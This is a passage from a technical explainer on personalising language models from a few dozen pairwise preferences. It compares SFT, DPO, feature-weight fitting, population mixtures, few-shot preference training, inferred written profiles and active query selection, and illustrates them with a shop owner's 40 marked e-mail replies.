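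Qian didn't train a model by SFT on the 89 preferred essays, so the study can't show directly what DPO adds to imitation. As a rough comparison, the earlier calculation showed that perfect imitation of the better of two drafts wins two times in three, or somewhat more if only clear winners remain in the data. A true win rate of 83% would be hard to reach by imitation alone and would mean that the rejected essays had contributed a good deal. However, the wider interval for the win rate includes two thirds.

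### Adding comparisons to a full training run

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, used more data and had people judge the results. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer in keeping with Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 comparisons, which the researchers mixed into a general training run with 2.9 million demonstrations and 195,000 comparisons. Three of the experts then compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written each one.

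The expert demonstrations had a large effect. The model trained with them won 51.3% of judgments against a baseline without them and lost 14.4%. In the rest, the two answers tied or both failed. Some of this advantage may reflect length, because the model's answers averaged 340 words against the baseline's 152, and longer answers won more often.

Adding the expert comparisons had a much smaller effect. The model trained on both kinds of data won 28.0% of judgments against the model trained only on the demonstrations and lost 20.9%, or about 126 wins to 94 losses. It therefore won 57% of the decided judgments. If all 220 were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 51% to 64% and just exclude an even split. But each question contributed three judgments of the same two answers, so Sencar and colleagues took a majority vote on each question. The difference was then no longer statistically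 significant (p = 0.166). The experts agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

This is weaker evidence against a second stage than it may seem. The model trained without the expert comparisons still went through DPO on the general ones, so the test measured the value of adding expert comparisons and provides little evidence about DPO as a whole. The expert comparisons also repeated much of what SFT had already taught, because their prompts came from the demonstration data and an expert wrote the preferred response in 91% of pairs. Most of what DPO could add was information about the rejected responses.

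### Using the same examples in both stages

Raghavendra and colleagues never used the same prompt in both stages, because early trials with shared prompts had given worse results, though they publish no figures for those trials. The repair shop's recipe shares more than prompts between the stages, since it uses the same 40 replies in both.

A long warm start would make the overlap harmful because it would leave DPO little room to raise the preferred replies. Suppose the model has memorised a preferred reply during SFT, raising the reply's log-probability from −12 to −1. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so DPO can raise it by at most 1 nat more. With beta at 0.1, a margin of 1.4 requires the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies to shift apart by 14 nats, so at least 13 must come from lowering the rejected reply's log-probability. Training then teaches the model to avoid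 the rejected wording and hardly anything else. The DPO loss doesn't reveal this problem, because it measures change only from the warm-started model.

Someone with 40 pairs could instead use 20 in each stage, but that also has a drawback. In the sonnet experiment, withholding half the poems from SFT lowered the model's score by 0.29, and DPO on the withheld half then raised it by 0.28. The model that used all the poems in both stages scored higher, 41.94 against 41.74. The differences are within the noise, but they give no reason to split a small dataset. A short warm start on all 40 replies, stopped before the model memorises them, leaves DPO enough to learn from.

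### Why the results differ

The source of the preferred responses explains much of the difference in results. SFT did well when those responses were better than anything the model would normally write, such as expert answers or worked solutions. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found the same for filling gaps in code, where SFT on the correct code matched or beat every method that also used the rejected code. DPO on the same pairs collapsed, possibly because it encouraged the model to write past the end of the gap.

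DPO can outperform SFT when the preferred responses are only the better of several ordinary ones. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Mistral-7B won less than 2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after SFT on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, and more than 9% after DPO. SFT probably did worse because it trained the model to copy responses that were better than the alternatives but still weren't good examples.

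Whether the model can already do the task matters at least as much. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO without a warm start to give Qwen3-8B an arbitrary preference for one item in a list, such as a bolt cutter. Across 50 such items, the model chose the preferred one 27% of the time on average before training and 88% after. It could already name any item in the list, so DPO only had to change how often it chose each one. Reasoning in a new format is harder to teach this way. With 2,000 reasoning examples, *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) got lower scores from DPO alone than from SFT followed by DPO.

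The effect of model size is harder to separate from other factors. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, DPO without SFT did little for 1-billion-parameter base models but eventually improved 8-billion-parameter ones on style. Yet the model in Qian's study changed a great deal with only 0.6 billion parameters. It was instruction-tuned and learned from its own drafts, and these differences seem to have mattered more than its size.

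The amount of training also differed. Qian made 300 updates on 89 pairs, at twice the learning rate that Raghavendra and colleagues used for their 13 or so updates on 100 pairs. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a crude measure of how much training can change a model, and by that measure Qian's run had about 46 times as much training. This difference may explain some of the apparent disagreement over whether DPO works with so few pairs.

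Finally, the measured gain will be larger when a judge applies the same taste to the training pairs and the test than when three experts who rarely agree do the judging. Consistent labels also carry more information, by the earlier count of bits. A human owner would probably see a result between the two, since one person's judgments are more consistent than a panel's but less consistent than a model's.

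### When each stage is worth doing

A warm start is necessary when the model almost never produces what the owner wants and the owner has examples that show it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly recommends SFT first if the model can't yet make attempts worth grading, and skipping it if the attempts are well-formed and vary in quality. The owner can check this in a few minutes by generating ten drafts for each of several old e-mails. If some could be sent unchanged, the model can learn from comparisons between drafts. If no draft mentions a price, the owner should write or edit some replies and begin with SFT on those.

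The warm start is probably redundant when an instruction-tuned model is trained on pairs of its own drafts. The closest evidence is Qian's result, which came from DPO alone. However, the shrinking essays suggest that new drafts could also get shorter, particularly for an owner who also prefers the shorter reply 85% of the time. Adding a lightly weighted SFT term and checking the length of new drafts are sensible precautions.

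Once the marks exist, the second stage runs quickly, but testing whether it helped takes much longer. Qian's training took four and a half minutes. If DPO's true win rate against the warm-started model were 57%, as in the decided judgments of Sencar and colleagues, the owner would need about 370 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At half a minute each, those comparisons would take about three hours to read, compared with twenty minutes for the original marks.

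DPO is therefore most useful when the rejected replies clearly show something that is hard to learn from the preferred ones, as with the habit of opening with thanks. An effect of that size should be visible in 50 new e-mails. If the owner can't see a difference in them, the simpler model is good enough.

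## Reducing what has to be learned

Forty comparisons are more useful when there are fewer unknowns to learn from them. Under the earlier bound, cutting the number of unknown weights from 1,000 to 20 helps about as much as collecting 50 times as many comparisons. The missing information then has to come from a fixed list of features, the choices of other people, or a written description of the person's taste, and each of these makes some tastes impossible to learn.

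### A fixed list of features

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than 100 choices per person. The method starts with a questionnaire that is the same for everyone, in which each person picks one of several possible responses to each question.

GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ. For a questionnaire about explanations, these included humour, technical jargon, precision and visual imagery. A small language model then scores every response from 1 to 5 on every feature. Each score is an average weighted by the probability the model gives each number, so if it puts 45% on a 3 and 55% on a 4, the response gets 3.55. Using only the most probable number lowered the method's accuracy on new questions by 2.4 to 9 percentage points.

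The person's choices come in only at the next step, which fits one weight per feature. If $\phi(x,y)$ stands for the 20 feature scores of a response and $\lambda$ for the person's 20 weights, the chance of picking response $k$ out of $K$ is:

$$P(y_k \text{ wins}\mid x) = \frac{e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the score is a weighted sum of features. Fitting finds the weights that make the person's choices most probable. The problem is convex, so fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Fitting the weights of eight users took about 7 seconds on one ordinary CPU, while training full reward models on the same data took 50 minutes on a high-end GPU.

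Convexity doesn't prevent overfitting, though. If the shop owner had marked the 40 pairs by tossing a coin for each, the chance that some set of weights on 20 features reproduced every mark would still be 50%, by a classic theorem about separating points with a plane. With 10 features the chance falls to about 1 in 1,900, and with 5 to about 1 in 6 million. When a perfect fit exists, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, the same problem that DPO has with single judgments. An owner with 40 pairs should therefore ask for five to ten features, or add a penalty on large weights.

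In the last step, the fitted score replaces the person's judgments. The language model writes new responses to the training questions, and the score is used to rank them. One version then trains the model with SFT on the best of ten responses, and another trains it with DPO on pairs. Both versions repeat this for five rounds, and each round keeps the best response from the previous round so that the best score can't fall.

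Using the score to pick the best of ten drafts raises the low limit on how much the model can improve by imitating the better of two. A model that imitated the best of ten perfectly would score higher than a fresh draft ten times in eleven. The shop owner would have to read 400 drafts in every round to pick those winners by hand.

### What FaST achieved

Thonet and colleagues tested the method on two questionnaires. The first describes 129 situations in a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions, and its users are ten characters. The second has 100 general questions, each with four possible explanations. Its eight users cover every combination of three traits: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. They used half of each questionnaire for training, which gave 64 choices per character in the first and 50 per user in the second.

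GPT-4o simulated all 18 users, generated the responses they chose from, and proposed the features. A related model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the final text. The results therefore show that the method can recover a taste that one language model simulates consistently, which is easier than recovering a person's. Each choice was among three or four responses, so each training set could also carry about 100 bits of information, compared with at most 40 for the shop owner's marks.

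On new questions, the feature weights predicted the user's choice 69.4% of the time in the role-playing game and 75.3% for explanations. An earlier method that also fits weights to features came closest, at 66.5% and 72.8%. The best full reward models reached 63.9% and 72.0%, and guessing would give 33% and 25%. The reward models had memorised their training data, with 96% to nearly 100% accuracy on it, compared with 75% to 81% for the feature weights.

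These results depend heavily on the model that scores the features, which here was Phi-4-Mini. With Llama 3.2 3B as the scorer, the feature weights were only 1.3 points ahead of a Llama reward model in the role-playing game and level with it on explanations. Doubling the list to 40 features made almost no difference. A different list of 20, which GPT-4o drew up from other questions, scored 2 to 3 points lower.

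GPT-4o-mini scored the text of each response from 0 to 5 for how well it suited the user. The table shows each method's gain over the unadapted Llama 3.2 3B and how often its responses beat that model's.

| Method | Gain, role-play | Gain, explanations | Average gain | Win rate over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training choices in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 70.0% |
| The same, after writing a description of the user | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 74.8% |
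| SFT on the chosen responses | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 69.0% |
| DPO | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 75.3% |
| Ordinary reward model, then rounds of SFT | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 74.2% |
| FaST with rounds of DPO | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 77.8% |
| FaST with rounds of SFT | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o, told the user's full profile | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 94.9% |

FaST's lead over DPO comes mostly from the role-playing game. On explanations, DPO scored almost as well and had a slightly higher win rate, 75.8% against 73.8% for the best-scoring version of FaST. Plain DPO also clearly beat plain SFT here, even though GPT-4o, not the model being trained, wrote the chosen responses. This is further evidence that an instruction-tuned model can learn from a few dozen comparisons without a warm start.

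With only 16 training choices, FaST's text scored nearly as well as with the full set, and its predictions for the explanation users barely got worse. The explanation result is less surprising because those users differ on three either-or traits, so three bits are enough to tell all eight apart. Real people's tastes are more complex, and Thonet and colleagues say these profiles may miss that richness.

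### Putting the choices in the prompt

Many-shot prompting, the first row of the table, involves no training. It puts the person's past choices into the prompt, and the model infers the pattern from them. Its average score was lower than SFT's, but its win rate was slightly higher. When the model wrote a description of the user before answering, its average score matched SFT's and its win rate came close to DPO's.

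Many-shot prompting failed to predict choices well, getting at most 46% right in the role-playing game and 38% on explanations. Thonet and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, since the model had to give the number of a response, which is unlike the text it learned from. Language models are better suited to writing in a preferred style than to classifying, so a poor score at predicting choices is weak evidence of how well a model can write in that style.

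The shop owner can try this in a few minutes, and a more laborious method is worth using only if it works better. The models in these tests had only 3 billion weights, and a larger current model would probably make better use of the examples. The drawback is that forty e-mails of 100 tokens, each with two replies of about 150, add 16,000 tokens to every request.

### Tastes that the features leave out

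A feature list can help recover a preference even when the options being compared fit it poorly, as with Grog, an impulsive half-orc barbarian in a role-playing task. GPT-4o mostly proposed actions that were too careful for him, so even the ones chosen on his behalf scored only 2.87 out of 5 for fit, against 3.46 for the average character. FaST still raised his score to 3.30. Choosing the least timid of three actions indicates that he prefers bolder ones, even if all three are timid, and the weights learned for directness and physical effort also apply to bolder actions that weren't among his options.

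His weights are a less reliable guide to his character. The largest, 0.35, is on "risk assessment", which GPT-4o had defined as evaluating or mitigating danger. That hardly fits a barbarian who ignores the rules. Perhaps the scoring model scored any action that involved danger highly, or the feature was correlated with another that did matter to him. Thonet and colleagues hope that users will inspect the features and opt out of those they dislike, but a user who reads the weights literally could be misled.

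The fit can extend a preference to new cases only if the feature behind that preference is on the list. If the shop owner's list includes length and plainness but nothing about missing information, the fit cannot account for the six longer replies the owner chose and treats them as noise.

This omission would cause problems in the last step of FaST. In the earlier example, the model's drafts averaged 170 tokens, and the replies the owner preferred averaged about 150. If the fitted score depended on length alone, the highest-scoring of ten drafts would average about 93 tokens, and later rounds would shorten the replies further. The owner has never approved of replies like these, and many of them would leave out the price.

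To find the missing feature, the owner can start by reading the pairs that the fitted score gets wrong, which here are the six exceptions. They should suggest a feature such as "leaves out what the customer needs to know", which adds only one more weight.

A language model can also suggest how much each feature is likely to matter. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Goodman, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), the model ranks the features by importance to give a starting estimate of the weights, which the person's comparisons then correct. This restriction is softer because every weight can still change, but if the starting estimate is wrong, some of the comparisons are needed to correct it.

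### Borrowing from other people's choices

Recommender systems have long dealt with people who give them little data by assuming that tastes overlap. Each person's scores for all possible responses can be written as one row of a table. If every row is a mixture of the same few underlying rows, other people's choices can determine those underlying rows, and a newcomer's choices only have to determine the mixture.

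Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, applied this to language models. They write the score of person $i$ as a mixture of $B$ shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y), \qquad w_{ib}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib} = 1$$

Training fits the functions $R_b$ and everyone's weights together, using many people's comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model. For a new person, the functions stay fixed and training fits only the weights $w_{ib}$. With five functions, that leaves four free numbers, because the weights add up to 1.

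Suppose three functions reward brevity, warmth and thoroughness, and the shop owner's weights are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A terse reply that scores 2, 0 and 1 gets a total of 1.6, and a chatty one that scores 0, 2 and 3 gets 0.8. The difference of 0.8 gives the terse reply a 69% chance of winning. In practice, each function is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers from inside an existing reward model and has no such descriptive name. The weights in that sum are learned from many earlier users' data, so the shop owner's judgments don't have to determine them.

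An earlier method called PAL represents a person's taste as an ideal point in a space of responses and scores each response by its distance from that point. The point is a mixture of shared prototypes, so PAL again has to learn only a few mixing weights for a new user. A second version replaces the distance with a weighted sum, which makes it a special case of the formula above.

Bose and colleagues tested these methods on two collections of real people's choices. In the Reddit collection, 40 paid workers compared summaries, and half of the workers served as newcomers. In PRISM, people from 75 countries rated replies in their own conversations with 21 language models, and 643 of these people served as newcomers. The table shows how often each method predicted a newcomer's choice on new pairs. The shared model uses one score for everybody.

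| Data | Comparisons per newcomer | Shared model | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 100 comparisons from each earlier user | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, 150 comparisons from each earlier user | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

On the Reddit data, LoRe's advantage over the shared model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when the earlier users supplied more comparisons, so part of the apparent benefit of personal weights may come from training the shared model on too little data. People also judge summaries in fairly similar ways, so there may be little personal taste to learn.

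The PRISM result is much more impressive and harder to explain. Four comparisons carry at most 4 bits, yet with them LoRe beat the shared model by 10 points, a larger gain than the Reddit workers got from 50 comparisons. If everyone had the same weights, LoRe would be the same kind of linear score as the shared model, so a more flexible score can't account for the gain. It must come from the personal weights or from details of the training. Bose and colleagues repeated the test with 20 random splits, so luck is an unlikely cause, but a result this large needs replication on other data.

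The model must also write responses the person likes, as well as predict their choices. The people in these collections could no longer judge new text, so there is no test of whether they would have liked responses written to suit their weights. A fitted mixture could rank new drafts for training, as the feature score does in FaST. Alternatively, one could train a language model for each shared function and blend their outputs using the person's weights.

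### Training a model to adapt from examples

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *FSPO*, also learns from a population but needs no fitting for a new user. The new user's comparisons go into the prompt, as in many-shot prompting, but FSPO first trains the model on thousands of other people's examples to use such comparisons.

Each training step picks a user, places a few of that user's comparisons $D_i$ in the prompt, and trains the model on another of their comparisons:

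$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_w,y_l\mid D_i)\big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be the DPO or IPO loss, and IPO did slightly better. Because users disagree, to do well the model has to learn how the comparisons in the prompt bear on the next choice, rather than learn one answer for everybody. Training has the usual two stages but runs only once for the whole population.

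Real data from enough people didn't exist, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million comparisons from simulated users. To get varied responses, they had models list several viewpoints on a question and answer from each one. To keep each user's choices consistent, they expanded the description those choices were based on. When a description didn't settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would justify the pick.

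With eight comparisons in the prompt, the FSPO-trained model beat the original Llama 3.2 3B 82.6% of the time on open-ended questions from simulated users it hadn't seen. The original model with the same comparisons in its prompt won 63.2% of the time. Training mattered less when users' preferences were easy to infer. When users differed only in their level of education, from elementary school to expert, prompting alone won 92.4% of the time and the FSPO-trained model won 97.8%.

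Some of that improvement comes from training on preferences in general rather than from personalisation. Ordinary IPO, trained on everyone's comparisons together with nothing about the user in the prompt, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. FSPO won 65.7% of the time with one comparison in the prompt, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four. It was clearly better than ordinary IPO only with eight.

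FSPO had encouraging results in a small test with real people. Fifty people recruited online each marked nine pairs, then chose between responses to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's response to the original model's 68% of the time, and to the response of a model trained with SFT on the same synthetic data 72% of the time. Even if each person is counted as a single result, the 95% interval for the 68% figure is about 54% to 79%, which is above the 50% expected by chance.

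The study is limited evidence about the shop owner for two reasons. It didn't include the model trained with ordinary IPO, so it can't distinguish answers that are better in general from answers that suit the individual. Singh and colleagues also held length and formatting constant and asked for recommendations, such as a new hobby, so participants could express a taste for one kind of hobby over another but had little chance to show that they liked short replies.

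FSPO also predicted real people's choices in PRISM with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for ordinary IPO. FSPO's accuracy was well above LoRe's 71.0%, though the two studies may have divided the data differently.

### People unlike the population

A model that borrows from a population can only learn tastes that the population has. LoRe scores replies with a mixture of shared functions, using positive weights that add up to 1, so if every shared function scores a longer reply above a shorter one, every mixture does too. A shop owner who likes short replies could mark a thousand pairs without changing that. Those pairs would easily train a separate model to prefer short replies, so beyond some number of comparisons the shared functions do more harm than good.

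In their most favourable test, Bose and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 1,000 newcomers whose tastes really were mixtures of ten existing reward models. With nine comparisons from each newcomer, LoRe predicted between 93% and 96% of their choices. The much lower figures for real people are a better guide to performance in practice.

FSPO has no such strict limit, because a language model can in principle respond to anything in its prompt. But the model performs less well as preferences get further from those it was trained on. In one test, it learned to write reviews for users who were concise, verbose, positive or negative. It won 80.4% of comparisons with the original model for those users, and 73.6% for users who combined two of the traits, such as concise and negative. Singh and colleagues didn't test preferences about qualities the simulated users never cared about, which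 would be harder still.

Training a model on opposite tastes together widens the range of tastes it can reach. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, gave models the same dilemmas with opposing preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them, and told them which preference to follow. SFT on one side alone raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on that side from 48% to 85% but lowered its accuracy on the other from 64% to 35%. Training on both sides of each dilemma gave 88% and 82%. Training on a population whose members mostly agree could likewise make the opposite taste harder to reach than it was in the original model.

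The rule "choose the shorter reply" agrees with 34 of the shop owner's 40 marks. A borrowed score can be checked against the same marks. If it agrees with fewer than 34, it doesn't capture the owner's main preference, which is for shorter replies.

### Descriptions inferred from the choices

A written description can also capture a person's preferences, without fitting any weights. A language model reads the person's choices and writes a sentence such as "prefers short, plain replies but wants prices included". The model that drafts the replies then gets this sentence with each new e-mail. It has already learned nearly everything it needs to act on the sentence, including what "plain" means, from other text.

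Singh and colleagues extended FSPO by training the model to infer a description of the user from the eight comparisons before answering. They rewarded descriptions that were closer to the simulated user's real one. The win rate rose from 82.6% to 90.3%, almost the 90.9% that the original model reached when given the true description.

Simulated users are an easy case, though, because GPT-4o made their choices by reading a written description of their tastes. Even so, eight comparisons can't recover much of the detail. One simulated user was a 53-year-old travel blogger who liked dark humour, spontaneous adventures and long-term financial security. The inferred description covered human connection, nature, personal growth and sustainability, but not the travel blog or the humour. The model then recommended volunteering in a community garden, which may have suited her but would also have suited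 many other people.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train the model that writes the descriptions without needing any true ones. A description is good if it helps a second model tell the person's preferred responses from the rejected ones. The measure is the DPO loss with the description $z$ added to the prompt of the model, but not to that of the reference:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x,z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x,z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

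For a pair in which the owner chose the reply that gave the price, the description "wants short replies that still give the price" might raise the log-probability of the chosen reply by 6 nats and lower the other's by 4. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. The description "values good customer service" might raise both log-probabilities by 2 nats, which leaves the loss at 0.69, the same as for a random guess. POPI writes several descriptions for each person and uses reinforcement learning to favour those with a lower loss than the rest. This discourages the vague praise that the travel blogger received.

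The descriptions became shorter during training even though the loss did not penalise length, probably because only words that helped to predict choices earned a reward. Across four benchmarks, POPI generally did better than other methods that share one model among all users. It also shortened the text added to the prompt up to tenfold compared with giving the model the raw data. For the shop owner, the reduction could be larger, since a sentence or two would replace 16,000 tokens of old e-mails.

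Written descriptions of preferences can also be reused with other models. A LoRA file works only with the weights it was trained on, and LoRe's mixing weights are useless without LoRe's scoring functions. POPI's descriptions generally worked with other models, including commercial ones available only through a company's servers. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that written profiles can transfer between models. Being able to switch models matters to someone whose provider may withdraw a fine-tuned model at short notice.

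### When words carry more than choices

An inferred description can't contain more information about the owner than the 40 marks it came from. If the marks don't show whether the owner cares about length or plainness, the model that writes the description has to guess, and the description may sound more certain than it is. But the owner can read the description and correct it, adding information that the marks didn't contain. This is much harder to do with 20 weights and impossible with a LoRA file.

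The owner could also write the description from the start. Writing "Keep it short, and always give the price" takes less than a minute and states directly what could only be guessed from the six exceptions. Thonet and colleagues argue that people often find it hard to state what they want accurately, so they use a questionnaire. Some parts of a taste are easy to state, while others show only in the choices.

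The best evidence on this comes from recommending products, films and the like, where the choices are clicks or ratings rather than comparisons of text. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) noted that few controlled studies had compared written preferences with lists of liked items. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found that predictions from written profiles were substantially better than predictions from other users' behaviour when a person had little history, and remained competitive as the history grew. A language model could also turn the profiles into a short table of features with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the table and the profiles contain much the same information.

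Combining the sources worked best in that study, and the same will probably hold for comparisons of text. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) combines them for people looking for a home to rent. A language model interviews each person to get a first estimate of their taste, and pairwise comparisons then refine it. The shop owner could do something similar by writing down a few rules and using comparisons only for what the rules don't cover.

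The owner may be unable to put some of their taste into words. They might dislike a breezy tone in the model's drafts without being able to say which phrases cause it, or they might write "friendly" and mean something quite different from what the model produces when given that word. The 40 marks can expose such gaps. The owner writes the description without looking back at the pairs, and a model then uses it to guess which reply won each time. If it gets 39 right, the description has captured the exceptions as well as the preference for short replies. If it gets 34 and misses the same six that the length rule misses, the owner should reread those six and try to say what was wrong with the shorter replies. If they can't, the pairs are the only record of the reason and should go into the training data.

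## Choosing which pairs to ask about

The shop owner compared whatever two replies the model wrote to each e-mail, even when the owner's choice was easy to predict. The owner could instead spend the same twenty minutes on pairs selected so that each answer rules out as much as possible. How much this helps depends on whether the answers are used to pick a response or to train the model.

### What one answer rules out

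Suppose again that the owner's taste depends only on shortness and plainness, with weights $w_s$ and $w_p$. The weights mark a point on a plane, and the owner's choice between two replies should depend only on that point's direction from the origin. If reply A is shorter by 2 points and reply B is plainer by 1, the owner should pick A when $2w_s > w_p$. The line $2w_s = w_p$ cuts the plane in half, and the owner's answer rules out every direction on one side of it.

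At first the direction could lie anywhere within 360 degrees. A pair whose line runs through the middle of the remaining range halves it, so six well-chosen pairs narrow it to 5.6 degrees. Random pairs do much worse, because once the range is narrow, most lines fall outside it and the answers don't narrow it further. After 40 random pairs, the remaining range still averages 8.8 degrees. The comparison assumes that the owner never makes a mistake and that there is always a pair whose line runs close to the middle.

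### Finding one good response

UserAlign, the method in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, applies this idea to a single request. For a question such as what to cook tonight, GPT-4o writes 20 candidate answers. It writes half directly from the question. For the other half, it lists interests a person might have and writes an answer to suit each one. Another model turns each answer into 64 numbers, and the person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of these numbers, with unknown weights $\theta$. Image requests have 40 candidates with 512 numbers each.

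After each choice, UserAlign works out which weights are still plausible. It starts from a confidence set:

$$\Theta_t = \big\{\theta : \|\theta\| \le S,\;\; \mathcal{L}_t(\theta) \le \mathcal{L}_t(\hat\theta_t) + b_t\big\}$$

Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the best fit to the $t$ choices so far, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the total Bradley-Terry loss on those choices, and $S$, which is 3 in the tests, limits the size of the weights. The tolerance $b_t$ is wide enough to keep the true weights in the set with 95% probability, even if some choices are mistakes, but it is far too wide for a short session. With 64 features, $b_t$ is always above 660, while the loss on a single choice is at most about 3 for any permitted weights, so the set excludes no permitted weights in the first 200 comparisons. In the tests, every run of this version at the strictest setting reached the limit of 199 comparisons.

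UserAlign therefore assumes that the person never makes a mistake. It discards any weights that score the loser of a past pair above the winner.

Each new pair consists of the current favourite and its strongest challenger. The favourite has the highest score under the best-fitting weights, and the challenger is the candidate with the largest possible lead over it under any weights still in the set. Suppose soup is the favourite, and the remaining weights put curry at most 0.9 ahead of soup and pasta at most 0.4 ahead. The next pair is then soup and curry. UserAlign stops and returns the favourite once the largest possible lead is no more than a threshold ε.

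The table shows results for ε = 0, which means UserAlign stops only when no remaining weights put another candidate ahead. GPT-4o-mini simulated the users from short written descriptions. Win rates are against the model's default response.

| Task | Candidates | Comparisons used | Win rate | Win rate with 20 random pairs (50 for images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% |
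| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 85.3% |
| Questions from specialist fields | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 81.6% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 84.0% |

These counts are less impressive when compared with a plain knockout, in which the person keeps the winner of each pair and compares it with the next candidate. A knockout finds the best of 20 candidates in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39. UserAlign can hardly do better at this setting, because with 64 adjustable weights and only 20 answers, the weights can usually be set to produce any ranking, so a candidate could still be the best until it loses a comparison.

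UserAlign needs fewer comparisons because it stops before the result is certain. With ε at 0.5, it needed 11.4 comparisons for food and still won every time. For the specialist questions it needed only 5.0, with a win rate of 84.8%, against 75.3% for five random pairs. The features matter most when the pool is large. A knockout among 1,000 food answers would take 999 comparisons, but UserAlign reached a win rate of 96.7% with 20, against 82.7% for random pairs.

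The study also recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played a described character, while others followed their own taste.

| Task | Comparisons | Whose taste | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | A character's | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food | 10 | Their own | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 20 | A character's | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images | 20 | Their own | 82.4% | 79.2% |

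Each win rate for UserAlign or random pairs comes from 120 sessions, so the standard error of each difference is about 5 points. The advantage for food is probably real, but the 3-point difference for images that people chose by their own taste could easily be due to chance.

### What a mistake costs

A single wrong answer from the shop owner makes UserAlign permanently discard the owner's true weights. If the owner gets 20% of answers wrong, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 11%, and of 20 in a row about 1%. There is no reason for UserAlign to ask about a pair whose outcome earlier answers already settle, so most mistakes will go undetected. If the answers do contradict each other, no weights remain, and UserAlign uses the best-fitting ones instead. Under those weights no challenger can beat the favourite, so UserAlign stops asking questions even though the contradiction is clear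 evidence of a mistake.

The researchers defend the assumption by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task. That is plausible, since the 20% figure comes from judgments made three days apart. A more cautious method would keep all the weights and lower the probability of those that disagree with an answer. At a 20% error rate, it would need three to four times as many questions as it would if the person never erred.

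UserAlign also leaves the language model unchanged, so the owner would have to answer new questions for each e-mail. At its strictest setting, UserAlign would use 40 comparisons to find the best reply to two e-mails. Those two replies would be good demonstrations, but they would provide little information about the other 38 e-mails.

### Starting from earlier users' choices

UserAlign learns about each person from scratch, but the method in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) uses what it learned from earlier users to help later ones. Students come to a tutoring chatbot one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous prover or a Socratic guide, and the student chooses between the two answers. The pairs depend on the student's earlier choices,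 whereas FaST uses a fixed questionnaire.

A student has to read both answers, so both count towards the system's regret, which measures how far they fall short of the best one:

$$\text{regret} = 2U_{\text{best}} - U_1 - U_2$$

Suppose the best style has a utility of 1 and the second best 0.9, and the system shows two styles worth 0.9 and 0.6. The regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Even a perfect system must show two different styles, so it has a regret of at least 0.1. The excess regret is therefore 0.4.

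CODuel fits a distribution of tastes to earlier students' completed sessions and uses it as the first guess about the next student. If this guess hasn't been predicting students' choices better than learning from scratch, CODuel doesn't use it. In three tests with 350 student sessions each, CODuel removed 48%, 44% and 46% of the excess regret that random pairs would have caused. Without earlier students' data, it removed 30%, 27% and 28%. A reference fitted to each student in hindsight removed 81% to 85%.

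Most of this improvement came from the better first guess, and little came from choosing questions for their information. CODuel can show a worse pair now if the answer should help later in the session, but in development tests this lowered excess regret by only 0.5%, which is within the noise. As more students used CODuel, its reduction in excess regret compared with learning from scratch grew from about 15% in the first quarter of the sessions to almost 30% in the last.

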